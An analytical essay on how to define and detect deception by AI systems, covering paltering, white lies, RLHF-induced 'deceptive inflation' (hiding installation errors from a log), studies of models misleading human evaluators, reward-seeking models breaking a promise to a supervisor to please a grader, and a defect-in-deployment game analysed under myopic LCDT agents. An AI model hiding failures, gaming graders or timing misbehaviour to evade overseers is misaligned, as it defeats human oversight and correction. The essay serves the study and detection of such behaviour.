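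This version of deception requires an intended decision and a false belief, but the false belief can be an unintended side effect. For example, a hiking guide tells a stranger to take the left path because the right one is flooded further on. The stranger sees no water and assumes that a rockfall has blocked the right path. If he knew there was no rockfall, he would go right. The guide intended him to go left, and he does so because of a false belief that she does not share. She therefore counts as deceiving him even if she never thought about rockfalls, whereas on the traditional definition she has only misled him by accident.

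If the stranger also gets the guide's nationality wrong, that side effect does not count, because it does not affect which path he takes and so is not a belief in the causal game. But the definition does not require the speaker to have caused the false belief. A doctor who persuades a patient with sound evidence could count as a deceiver if the patient's decision also depends on an old misconception that the doctor does not share.

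A loose definition of deception is useful to inspectors. Under a stricter one, a system that seeks only approval might not count as deceptive, because the overseer's false belief was never its goal.

### Misleading by true statements

John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. As Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary has not lied in the traditional sense, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. A criterion based on the aim correctly identifies her answer as deceptive, because she chose it for the false belief it would produce.

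Misleading someone with true statements is a common practice called paltering. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues studied it in negotiations. Negotiators who paltered tended to focus on the truth of what they had said, while their targets focused on the false impression it gave. Targets thought paltering was especially unethical in reply to a direct question.

Current tests of language models largely miss true statements that mislead. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and related failures. All 50 test whether models make things up and nine test whether they leave things out, but only three touch on misleading true statements, and none of the three focuses on them. Fact-checking will not catch such statements, so a system that deceives strategically may have reason to prefer them.

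The approval-seeking AI in the test-report example does what Mary does. Its program is flawed, and it shows the overseer a true result, the pass on the easy test. The overseer approves, as they would if they could see that the program was sound, but they would reject it if they could see that it was flawed. In causal-game terms, they therefore falsely believe it is sound. The AI intended the approval, and would have been willing to show the failed test if approval had been certain. It also knows that the program is flawed, so by this definition it has deceived the overseer.

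The same report could also be an honest mistake. If the AI had run only the easy test, it would have the same evidence as the overseer, and both would put the chance of a flaw at about 0.18. The AI's words and their effect on the overseer are the same in both cases, and only what the AI knew when it chose them differs. To tell whether the AI aimed to create a false belief, an inspector must therefore find out what it believes about the program as well as what it predicts the overseer will believe.

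Treating belief as all or nothing also causes trouble in this example. Before seeing any report, the overseer thinks the program is probably sound, with a 0.3 chance of a flaw. But 0.3 is above the limit of 0.2, so they would reject the program, just as they would after seeing a flaw. So in causal-game terms, they believe the program is flawed. The easy result lowers their estimate only from 0.3 to 0.18, but this counts as replacing a true belief with a false one. With a limit of 0.1, the same drop would not have changed any belief.

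### Simplifications and white lies

A tutor tells a pupil that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom as planets circle the sun. The tutor knows this is false and expects the pupil to believe it. Under a strict reading of the working definition, this and much other elementary science teaching are deception.

One defense of the tutor is that the false belief is only a side effect. The tutor wants the pupil to learn that an atom has a small, heavy center with light particles around it, and would still gladly use the planet comparison if the pupil could learn this without the false belief about paths. The approval-seeking AI, by contrast, would have no reason to mention the easy result if the overseer could not draw the wrong conclusion from it. An inspector could try to test for this difference by asking whether the system would still send the message if the false belief did not follow.

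Some tutors fail the test. To teach column subtraction, a teacher may tell children that they can't take 5 from 3 and so must borrow a ten. A child who didn't believe this might write −2 in the column. The teacher relies on the false belief to get the child to borrow.

White lies are harder to excuse as side effects. In an example that linguists put to people in Ecuador, Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. He says yes, although he thinks it is ugly and too tight. Jacobo is being kind, but he still wants Teresa to believe something he thinks is false. Mahon distinguishes white lies from polite untruths, such as a servant telling an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home." If the servant expects the visitor to understand that the time is inconvenient, the words work as a code, and no one acquires a false belief. If the visitor comes from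 a country without that custom, the same words could deceive him. The servant needs a listener model to predict how the visitor will take them. The woman who called Lebanese food "not bad" needs one too, since her friend may miss the reservation.

The criterion condemns white lies, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether people want AI systems to tell them. Developers have mostly decided that people do not. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act and why, rules out white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. It also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements.

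OpenAI (2025) took the same position on white lies in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. A model that says it is sure she will, if he is truly sorry, breaks the rule. The Model Spec recommends that the model sympathize but say it can't predict what she will do. The case resembles Michael and the bridge more than Jacobo and the dress, because the model has no basis for being sure that she will forgive him but doesn't know that she won't. The Model Spec also allowed natural replies to pleasantries such as "how are you?" if they were unlikely to make the user think that the model was human.

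That version also made exceptions. A developer could instruct a model to deflect questions about which company's model it was built on. The model could also lie as a last resort if someone kept probing for instructions explicitly marked as confidential and even a refusal would reveal those instructions. An inspector who found such a model aiming at a false belief would have to know what its instructions permitted before calling that a failure.

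OpenAI replaced that text in October 2026 with a version built around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes following relevant social norms. Those two values could conflict over Teresa's dress, since in many families the norm is to say yes. The requirement to be truthful about what the model knows would still rule out Jacobo's answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar overall, both philosophically and practically.

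These rules make white lies less of a problem for the criterion, at least for those companies' models. A model also has to recognize a white lie to avoid telling one, and some theory-of-mind tests cover this ability. Simplification is different, because a tutor who could never simplify would be much less useful.

### Scoring the listener's overall accuracy

An inspector could excuse the tutor for aiming at one false belief by judging the accuracy of everything the pupil believes afterwards, but that requires a way to add up accuracy. The informing score used earlier for the test-report example, the probability that the listener assigns to the truth, is flawed for this purpose because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose an AI is 60 percent sure that a program is sound. If the overseer is also 60 percent sure, the expected score by the AI's estimate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the AI can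 make the overseer completely sure, the expected score rises to 0.6.

The logarithm of that probability does not. If the AI gives soundness a probability *p* and the overseer gives it *q*, the AI expects

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. The AI does best by making the overseer exactly as confident as it is. A listener who is certain of the truth scores 0, and the score falls without limit as the listener approaches certainty in a falsehood.

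For the trusting overseer, the scores change as follows:

| Program | Report shown | Probability of the truth before | Probability of the truth after | Change in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Failed thorough test | 0.3 | 1 | +1.20 |
| Flawed | Passed easy test | 0.3 | 0.176 | −0.53 |
| Sound | Passed thorough test | 0.7 | 1 | +0.36 |
| Sound | Passed easy test | 0.7 | 0.824 | +0.16 |

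The easy result makes the overseer less accurate when the program is flawed, so the score picks out the deceptive report. Averaging over many reports would hide it. Take an approval-seeking AI that shows the thorough pass whenever its program is sound. Of all its programs, 70 percent are sound, 15 percent are flawed and fail both tests, and 15 percent are flawed but pass the easy one. Compared with sending no report, it changes the overseer's score by an average of

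0.7 × 0.36 + 0.15 × 1.20 − 0.15 × 0.53 ≈ 0.35.

The deceiver improves the score more than an AI that candidly reports only the easy result every time, which improves it by about 0.21. An inspector who asked only whether the overseer was better informed overall would pass the deceiver. An AI that always shows the thorough result improves the score by 0.61, so comparing each report with the best one available would expose the deception. But that standard is harsh for a tutor, who would fail it for choosing the second-best example.

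The score gives a sensible result for the atom example. Suppose the pupil starts out undecided on five yes-or-no questions, with a probability of 0.5 on each, for a total of −3.47. After hearing about the planets, the pupil gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on four questions and 0.1 on the question about paths, and the total rises to −2.72. If the pupil becomes so attached to the orbits that the probability on the paths question falls to 0.01, the total drops to −5.03, and the tutor would have done better to say nothing. Adding that the planets are only a rough picture would guard against this.

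Enough small truths can outweigh a large lie in a person's overall score. A swindler could teach an investor ten true facts about a company, raising the probability the investor assigns to the right answer on each from 0.5 to 0.99. This adds 6.8 to the investor's score. If the swindler also convinces the investor that the insolvent company is solvent, the probability assigned to the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.01, which subtracts only 3.9. The investor is then more accurate overall but is about to lose a great deal of money because of the lie.

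Counting only the questions that the listener cares about would stop this, because the investor cares about solvency and little about the rest. In the test-report example, the only such question is whether the program is flawed. But listeners don't always know what to ask. An overseer who has never imagined that the AI might alter its test records has no question about them. Someone would then have to decide what the overseer would care about after learning of the possibility, and if the AI decides, it gains a new way to leave things out. Also, if the pupil doesn't care about atoms, the tutor could say anything about them.

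Another fix is to judge the beliefs the listener ends up with. A teacher who says that you can't take 5 from 3 expects someone to introduce negative numbers later, and a guest is deceived about a surprise party only until they open the door. But it is hard to decide when to judge the beliefs. An overseer who approves a flawed program will probably discover the flaw once people start using it. If the overseer's beliefs are judged after that, they will be accurate, and an AI that hid the flaw could pass the test.

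It would help to set the deadline at the moment the listener acts on the belief in a way that is hard to undo. The overseer has to know about the flaw before approving the program, and the investor has to know about the insolvency before paying. A child doing column subtraction isn't about to make an irreversible choice that depends on negative numbers. This probably matches most people's judgments better than the other repairs, but it requires inspectors to do much more than read a system's aim. They would have to know which decisions are coming, which facts bear on them, and whether the system plans to supply the correction in time.

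### Indifference to the truth

"Aiming at false beliefs" has to mean trying to make someone believe something that the speaker knows to be false, or at least does not believe. If it meant preferring falsehood for its own sake, the criterion would apply to almost nobody. Even a swindler, who wants the customer to believe that an investment is sound, would usually be happy if it were.

Even so, many speakers are neither lying nor being honest. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a person who speaks for effect and does not care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, and an honest person keeps track of it to report it, but Frankfurt's bullshitter does not need to keep track of it at all.

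The approval-seeking AI is like the salesman who cares only about making the sale. An inspector who read its objective directly would find no preference for either true or false beliefs.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure such indifference in language models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). Their index compares a model's internal estimate of how likely a statement is to be true with whether the model asserts it. The index is high when the two are unrelated. It is low when a model asserts what it believes, and also when it reliably asserts the opposite, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. They found that training models on human approval ratings increased their indifference to the truth.

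In the test-report example, the definitions can still classify the indifferent AI as deceptive whenever it knows about the flaw. They work less well if it avoids finding out. An AI that expects the thorough test to go badly could run only the easy one, report the result truthfully, and hold the same 0.18 estimate as the overseer. Because their beliefs would match, even Carson's version of the definition would not classify the AI as deceptive. If developers penalized only the beliefs that a model knew to be false, they might teach it to avoid checking for flaws.

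## Optimizing beliefs instead of outcomes

An approval-seeking AI has no preference for false beliefs, so asking what a system is trying to improve may be more useful. On this view, a cooperative system tries to make things go well, while a deceptive one tries to make its overseer believe they went well.

In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, which made the evaluators think it was grasping the ball when it was not.

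### Actual value and believed value

Let *w* stand for everything that happens, and V(*w*) for how much it is worth to the overseer. The overseer sees only a part of it, *o*, and has to guess the rest, giving each possible course of events *w*′ a probability B(*w*′ | *o*). The value that the overseer believes in is the average over those guesses:

V_obs(*w*) = Σ B(*w*′ | *o*) V(*w*′).

One system chooses its actions to raise V, and the other chooses them to raise V_obs. If the overseer sees everything that matters, the two quantities are equal and the systems act alike. Suppose instead that an AI has a free hour before it hands over a program (the numbers are invented):

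| How the AI spends the hour | Gain in actual value | Gain in believed value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a crash that the overseer would notice | 3 | 3 |
| Closing a security hole that the overseer would never notice | 5 | 0 |
| Polishing the report | 0 | 4 |

The first objective favors closing the security hole, and the second favors polishing the report. The objectives rank two actions in opposite orders only if the overseer misjudges one relative to the other by more than the actual difference in their value. Small errors can therefore reverse the ranking only when the actions are close in value, but an overseer who can't see security holes at all makes much larger errors.

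### Two counterexamples

The contrast between optimizing beliefs and optimizing outcomes fails as a test for deception in the case of a tutor, whose job is to change what someone believes. If the pupil learns that 1/2 and 1/3 add up to 5/6, the lesson has gone well, even if nothing else in the world has changed. A rule that barred systems from working through their listeners' beliefs would therefore also bar tutoring.

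This criterion also fails for a strategic deceiver. A swindler wants money, which is an outcome, and cares about the investor's beliefs only because they lead to a payment. Similarly, an AI could want its overseer's approval as protection against retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions Joe Carlsmith's distinction between terminal and instrumental "training-gamers". Both kinds try to score well in training, but the terminal kind values the score itself, while the instrumental kind wants it as a means to something else.

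Whether a belief is the speaker's end or only a means is thus a separate matter from whether the speaker cares if it is true:

| | Wants the belief only if it is true | Wants the belief whether or not it is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief as an end** | A tutor wants a pupil to understand fractions | A braggart wants people to admire his war record |
| **Belief as a means** | An engineer tells a driver that a bridge is out, so that the driver will stop | A swindler tells an investor that a company is solvent, to get the money |

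The simple version of the criterion classifies speakers by row, so it wrongly labels the tutor deceptive and the swindler not deceptive. The difference that matters is between the columns. An approval-seeking AI belongs in the right column, whichever row it is in.

The simple version works better when the subject is the AI's own work. An overseer who asks for a program wants one that runs, and the overseer's opinion of the program is only a way of checking that it does. But the AI still has to report what it did, and a good report improves the overseer's beliefs without improving the program.

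### Training on what the evaluator can see

Developers can unintentionally train a system to optimize beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two attempts at a task. Developers fit a scoring model to those choices and then train the AI to get high scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this procedure rewards when the evaluators see only part of what the AI does.

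They assumed that an evaluator prefers attempt *w*₁ to attempt *w*₂ with probability

σ(β(V_obs(*w*₁) − V_obs(*w*₂))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Two attempts that look equally good each win half the time, and a larger β makes the evaluator more consistent. With enough comparisons, developers can infer from these win rates how much the attempts differ in believed value. Standard RLHF treats these differences as differences in actual value, as if the evaluator had seen everything. If what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, RLHF trains the AI to maximize average believed value, J_obs, instead of average actual value, J.

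An evaluator can err in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, V_obs(*w*) − V(*w*))

underestimation error = max(0, V(*w*) − V_obs(*w*))

Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the averages of these errors over everything the AI does. Since at most one of them is above zero for any attempt,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues used this to describe two ways training can go wrong, comparing the trained AI with one that has the highest possible actual value. In deceptive inflation, the trained AI has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, so it gives up actual value to leave less of its good work unnoticed.

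They proved that if RLHF favors an AI other than the one with the highest actual value, the AI it favors must show at least one of these faults. That AI has a higher J_obs than the best AI and a lower J, so its difference J_obs − J is larger. By the last equation, its E⁺ must be higher than the best AI's or its E⁻ must be lower.

#### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an AI installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. The AI can run the installation normally or add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the AI hides the failure, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

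Let the installation succeed half the time. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the AI never tried and that it hid a failure. A silent log therefore has a believed value of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so silence looks better. Each plan then has these averages:

| Plan | Actual value | Believed value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
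|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

RLHF picks the plan that hides errors, although logging them is worth half a point more. This is deceptive inflation. The evaluator is already quite suspicious, but RLHF would favor honest logging only if the evaluator were more than 5/6 sure that silence meant a hidden failure. The problem would not arise with an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the AI behaved, because believed and actual value would be equal on average, but Lang and colleagues called that case unrealistic.

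Lang and colleagues used simulations to test whether developers could correct for what the evaluator misses. They gave the learning procedure the exact beliefs the evaluator would hold after each log. This led to the best behavior in three of four settings, but in the setting described above, the AI still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices depend only on an average of the two outcomes' values. A scoring model can therefore fit every choice perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with the errors suppressed.

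#### Paying to be believed

Overjustification appears in a second example, where the AI has installed the programming language Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for it. Success is worth 5 points, failure costs 1, and both are equally likely. A successful installation normally leaves no message. The AI can instead ask for a long, detailed log, which the evaluator finds annoying enough to take a point off a success. The evaluator is a skeptic who sees silence and gives only a 10 percent chance that the AI quietly installed NumPy. Counting from the point where Python is in place:

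| Plan | Actual value | Believed value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects for the long log. The evaluator knows exactly what happened but would have been better off with the quiet installation. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

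If the evaluator is instead trusting, and believes a silent log has a 90 percent chance of meaning success, RLHF favors an AI that doesn't attempt the installation at all. The evaluator believes this choice has a value of 4.5, but its actual value is 0.

The same objective can therefore make an AI show true evidence, hide evidence or skip the work, depending on how suspicious the evaluator is. Treating all belief optimization as deception would mean calling the AI that produced the long log deceptive, although it misled nobody. Spending effort to inform someone is not always a fault either. If a client needs receipts, a contractor who spends time collecting them is doing the job, and the value function should count that work. Calling such effort overjustification assumes that V already includes the evaluator's need for evidence.

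These results concern what training rewards, not how the trained AI represents anything. Lang and colleagues deliberately defined deception so that it doesn't require intention. An AI with a fixed habit of suppressing error messages would therefore count as deceptive even if it had no model of the listener, just as Alice learned to hide her goal in the grid game without modeling Bob.

### Approval without correctness

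Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared each of two language models before and after RLHF. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

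People are too slow to score every output during training, so the researchers used an automatic score instead. For the reading task, they tried one score learned from human judgments of similar arguments and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

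Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgments. In all three set-ups, approval rose while correctness barely changed:

| Task and training score | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
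| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, each approval of a wrong output is an overestimation error in Lang and colleagues' sense. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, more outputs were correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

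The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The automatic score was also computed without the passage, so it could not reward the model for finding the right answer.

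Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model. They did not repeat the human judgments or retrain the programming model, but they found that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since human evaluators often lack the time to check long documents.

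That reply has some merit, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. If a model can't learn the truth and its score doesn't depend on the truth, it can only improve how convincing it sounds. The results are then evidence about the opportunity that training created, which is also what Lang and colleagues' mathematics describes, and only weak evidence about whether the model was aiming at anyone's beliefs. A model could learn that confident statistics score well without considering the reader, just as a student can learn that long essays get good marks.

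Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probing had spotted bad programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. We might expect this if the model had no separate plan to mislead, but the probe could also have missed one.

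### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Newer models also pursue high scores at the expense of good work. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely write the expected test answers directly into their programs and downplay problems in order to score well. It is hard to tell whether such a model is trying to get a high score from its grader, the usually automated process that scores its outputs, or has only picked up bad habits. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developers.

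*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user's request conflicted with what a grader seemed to reward. The user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Models don't always explain themselves so openly, and what they write may not match what they do. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on the models' behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports these experiments in full.

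To instill a belief, they trained a model on about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that took the belief for granted. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

The measure is the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader favors them and users don't, minus the same share when users favor them and the grader doesn't.

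The gap is positive when the model follows the grader's preference and negative when it follows the users'. The model has to learn what both parties prefer. If it learned only the grader's preference, it might infer that users share it and write comprehensions to please users. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to copy.

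Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whichever party the grader was set against. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

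They then did the same with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it could complete the task only by using it. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and taught the other copy the opposite. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
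|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the leadership demanded honesty had hardly changed its behavior. But it almost stopped breaking the promise when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

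This is better evidence about aims than Wen and colleagues had, because the researchers changed one of the model's beliefs and its behavior changed to match. A habit of breaking promises would not depend on what the grader likes. It still isn't evidence that the model aimed to give anyone a false belief, because its aim is a favorable verdict, and it misleads people when that helps. A model that uses single quotation marks to please a grader deceives nobody. In the promise task, the model misleads the supervisor, but the grader could run its tests and correctly record that the code works.

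Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that wants approval as protection for some other goal. In the table of four cases, the measure can suggest that a model belongs in the right-hand column, but not which row it belongs in. The distinction matters when the grader no longer has power over the model, because a model that wanted approval as protection would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

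The method did reasonably well on models with a known bias. For a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave gaps of 15 and 2. But a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the original model already did. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of a 2025 model, on mostly short tasks. Training on thousands of false documents may also change more than the intended belief.

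### Would the system still want the belief if it were false?

The difference between the columns is the part of the criterion that still holds. An inspector should ask whether the system would still try to produce a belief if it knew that belief was false.

A system that wants its overseer to be accurate will try to raise the overseer's confidence that a program is sound only if the program is sound, while an approval-seeking system will try to raise it regardless. The two can therefore be distinguished by whether the system would still try to raise that confidence if the program were unsound. The causal-game definition of intention depends instead on whether a system would change its strategy if the effect were guaranteed anyway.

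The tutor and the engineer pass because the tutor would not teach an answer that turned out to be wrong, and the engineer would not stop drivers at a sound bridge. The braggart and the swindler fail, as does the approval-seeking AI in the test-report example. That AI fails even when its program is sound and it shows the most informative result, so an inspector could in principle catch it before it has deceived anyone. The question also separates two AIs that both print a long log for a skeptical evaluator, because only the one that maximizes believed value would fake a log of a successful installation if it could do so without being caught.

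This version has its own problems. Speakers can fail because of what they would have said in other circumstances. For example, a car dealer who praises every car fails even when selling a good one, though that buyer has not been deceived. That would be unfair as a judgment of a single sale, but an inspector who must approve a model for all its future work has good reason to care what it would say in other cases. A teacher who tells children that they can't take 5 from 3 also fails, because the teacher wants them to believe something the teacher knows is false. And an AI would pass if it deliberately avoided finding flaws but would admit to any it knew of.

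The question is also hard to answer. Højmark and colleagues varied what a model believed about its grader's preferences. A direct test would instead vary what the model believes about its own work, for instance by letting it find a flaw in some programs and not in others. It would then check whether the model tries equally hard to get them all approved. But a model that recognizes the test can behave in whatever way it expects to score well. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's and the users' preferences in the prompt instead of training them in, one model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

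## Ruling out all influence on the overseer

An inspector may never find out whether a model would still promote a belief it knew to be false. A blunter rule avoids this question by forbidding the model from trying to influence its overseer at all, which also rules out trying to deceive the overseer.

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, defended a deliberately broad rule of this kind. They argued that defining deception precisely enough to catch every trick would require a detailed account of what people want, which is almost the whole problem of aligning AI. Enforcing the definition could also be hopeless, because cheating is often easier than detecting it. For example, an AI that paints can copy an obscure picture in far less time than anyone would need to find the original. If developers banned only the tricks they had thought of, the AI could still use others.

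Shimi and Hubinger chose to require a wider property, myopia. A myopic system takes the best action available now, without planning far ahead or biding its time, and most deception that isn't obvious takes planning. Nobody knows where to set a limit on how far ahead a system plans. If the limit is too short, the system is useless, and if it is too long, the system can still deceive. They instead limited which consequences the system takes into account, however near or distant.

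### Treating other agents' decisions as fixed

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action with the best effects. With LCDT, or "lonely" CDT, it does the same but leaves some of each action's effects out of its calculation.

The agent starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from its decision to whatever the decision affects. It follows each path of arrows until the path reaches another decision, either another agent's or a later one of its own. Then it deletes the arrow on that path that leads into that decision. An AI reporting to an overseer would still expect its report to appear on the overseer's screen, but would plan as if the report's contents had no effect on the overseer's verdict.

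The agent still needs a probability for each verdict. It calculates one from a fixed prior over its own action, a guess about what it will do that stays the same while it compares its options. In the test-report example, suppose the flawed program has passed only the easy test and the AI's prior gives each report a probability of one half. Only reporting the easy pass would win approval, so the AI plans as if the chance of approval were one half whichever report it gives. If approval is its only goal, both reports get the same score, and it has no reason to choose the misleading one.

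The agent deletes the arrows only while it is choosing. The rest of the time, it can keep an accurate model of how people react to its actions and improve that model with experience. The rule restricts only how the agent uses this model, so an inspector could find a very good listener model inside an LCDT agent.

### Defecting where the overseer can see

Shimi and Hubinger tested the rule on a simplified version of the problem a deceptive model faces. An agent passes through training stages, where an overseer is present, and then deployment stages, where there is none. At each stage it can cooperate or defect, but it can't tell which stage it is in and doesn't remember earlier ones. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. An agent that cooperates moves on to the next stage, and one that cooperates to the end gets nothing.

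Suppose there is one stage of each kind. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it has to defect with the same probability *p* in both, and it can expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *p* × 4 = 5*p* − 4*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger give one third, which fits the payoffs of the older "absent-minded driver" puzzle they adapted.) An agent gains more from behaving well in training when it will have more chances to defect later. With ten deployment stages instead of one, the best probability drops to about 24 percent, so the overseer would see nothing wrong in training about three times in four.

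An LCDT agent always defects. In training, its action affects what happens next only through the overseer's decision, so it plans as if defecting and cooperating led to the same result. In deployment, defecting earns 4. The agent doesn't know which stage it is in, but it thinks defecting can only help, so it defects at the first training stage.

Shimi and Hubinger intended this. They wanted the agent to misbehave in deployment only if it also misbehaved in training, where developers can see the problem and correct it. They weren't trying to make the agent good, though an agent with good aims would cooperate throughout. The agent has no reason to rewrite itself to escape the rule, because it treats its own later decisions as beyond its influence too.

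### What the rule costs and what it misses

An AI that is indifferent between a misleading report and an honest one also has no reason to be honest. Shimi and Hubinger conceded that when an agent's reward depends on a human's approval, LCDT makes the agent indifferent among all its actions, even if it knows exactly what the human wants. An LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, because it plans as if the request would change nothing. A tutor that followed LCDT would have no reason to pick one example over another.

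The rule also depends on the agent's diagram labeling people as agents. If the diagram represents a person as many small mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, it contains no decision with incoming arrows to delete. The rule would then let the agent manipulate the person as freely as any object. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that systems trained on human writing would pick up our habit of seeing agents everywhere, which would at least err on the safe side.

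Commenters on the post found other gaps. In one example, a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent predicts which one and swaps the wires so that the person gets the opposite of what they intended. LCDT allows this because the swap affects only the consequences of the person's decision, not the decision itself. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, and developers would see it in training. That is probably right for crude cases, but the commenter had already pointed out that training away every swap developers notice would leave the ones they missed.

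Critics also said that the rule can make an agent plan with an incoherent picture of the world. An agent that burns someone's kite may be almost certain that the kite is gone and still expect the owner to keep flying it. They worried that such an agent would accept terrible side effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere, and one commenter concluded that an LCDT agent could be coherent only if it thought its actions did nothing. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it arises only when the agent chooses an action, and any bad behavior it causes should appear in training. Shimi denied that there was any incoherence, because the agent chooses using only the diagram with the arrows already deleted, and nothing in that diagram contradicts the deletions.

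Their main answer was that an LCDT agent can be useful without influencing anyone, because it can work as a simulator. Suppose a person will choose A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, and the agent earns 1 for making the same choice. The agent's choice has no effect on the person's, so there is no arrow to delete, and the agent picks B. Similarly, an agent could earn its reward by matching what a trusted adviser would say. Shimi and Hubinger had in mind HCH, an idealized human who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

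This partly solves the problem with the tutor. A system that imitates a good tutor would give the example the tutor would give. To find that example, it would have to predict what the pupil would think, as the tutor would. The listener model would shape the whole answer, even though the system would aim only to imitate the tutor accurately.

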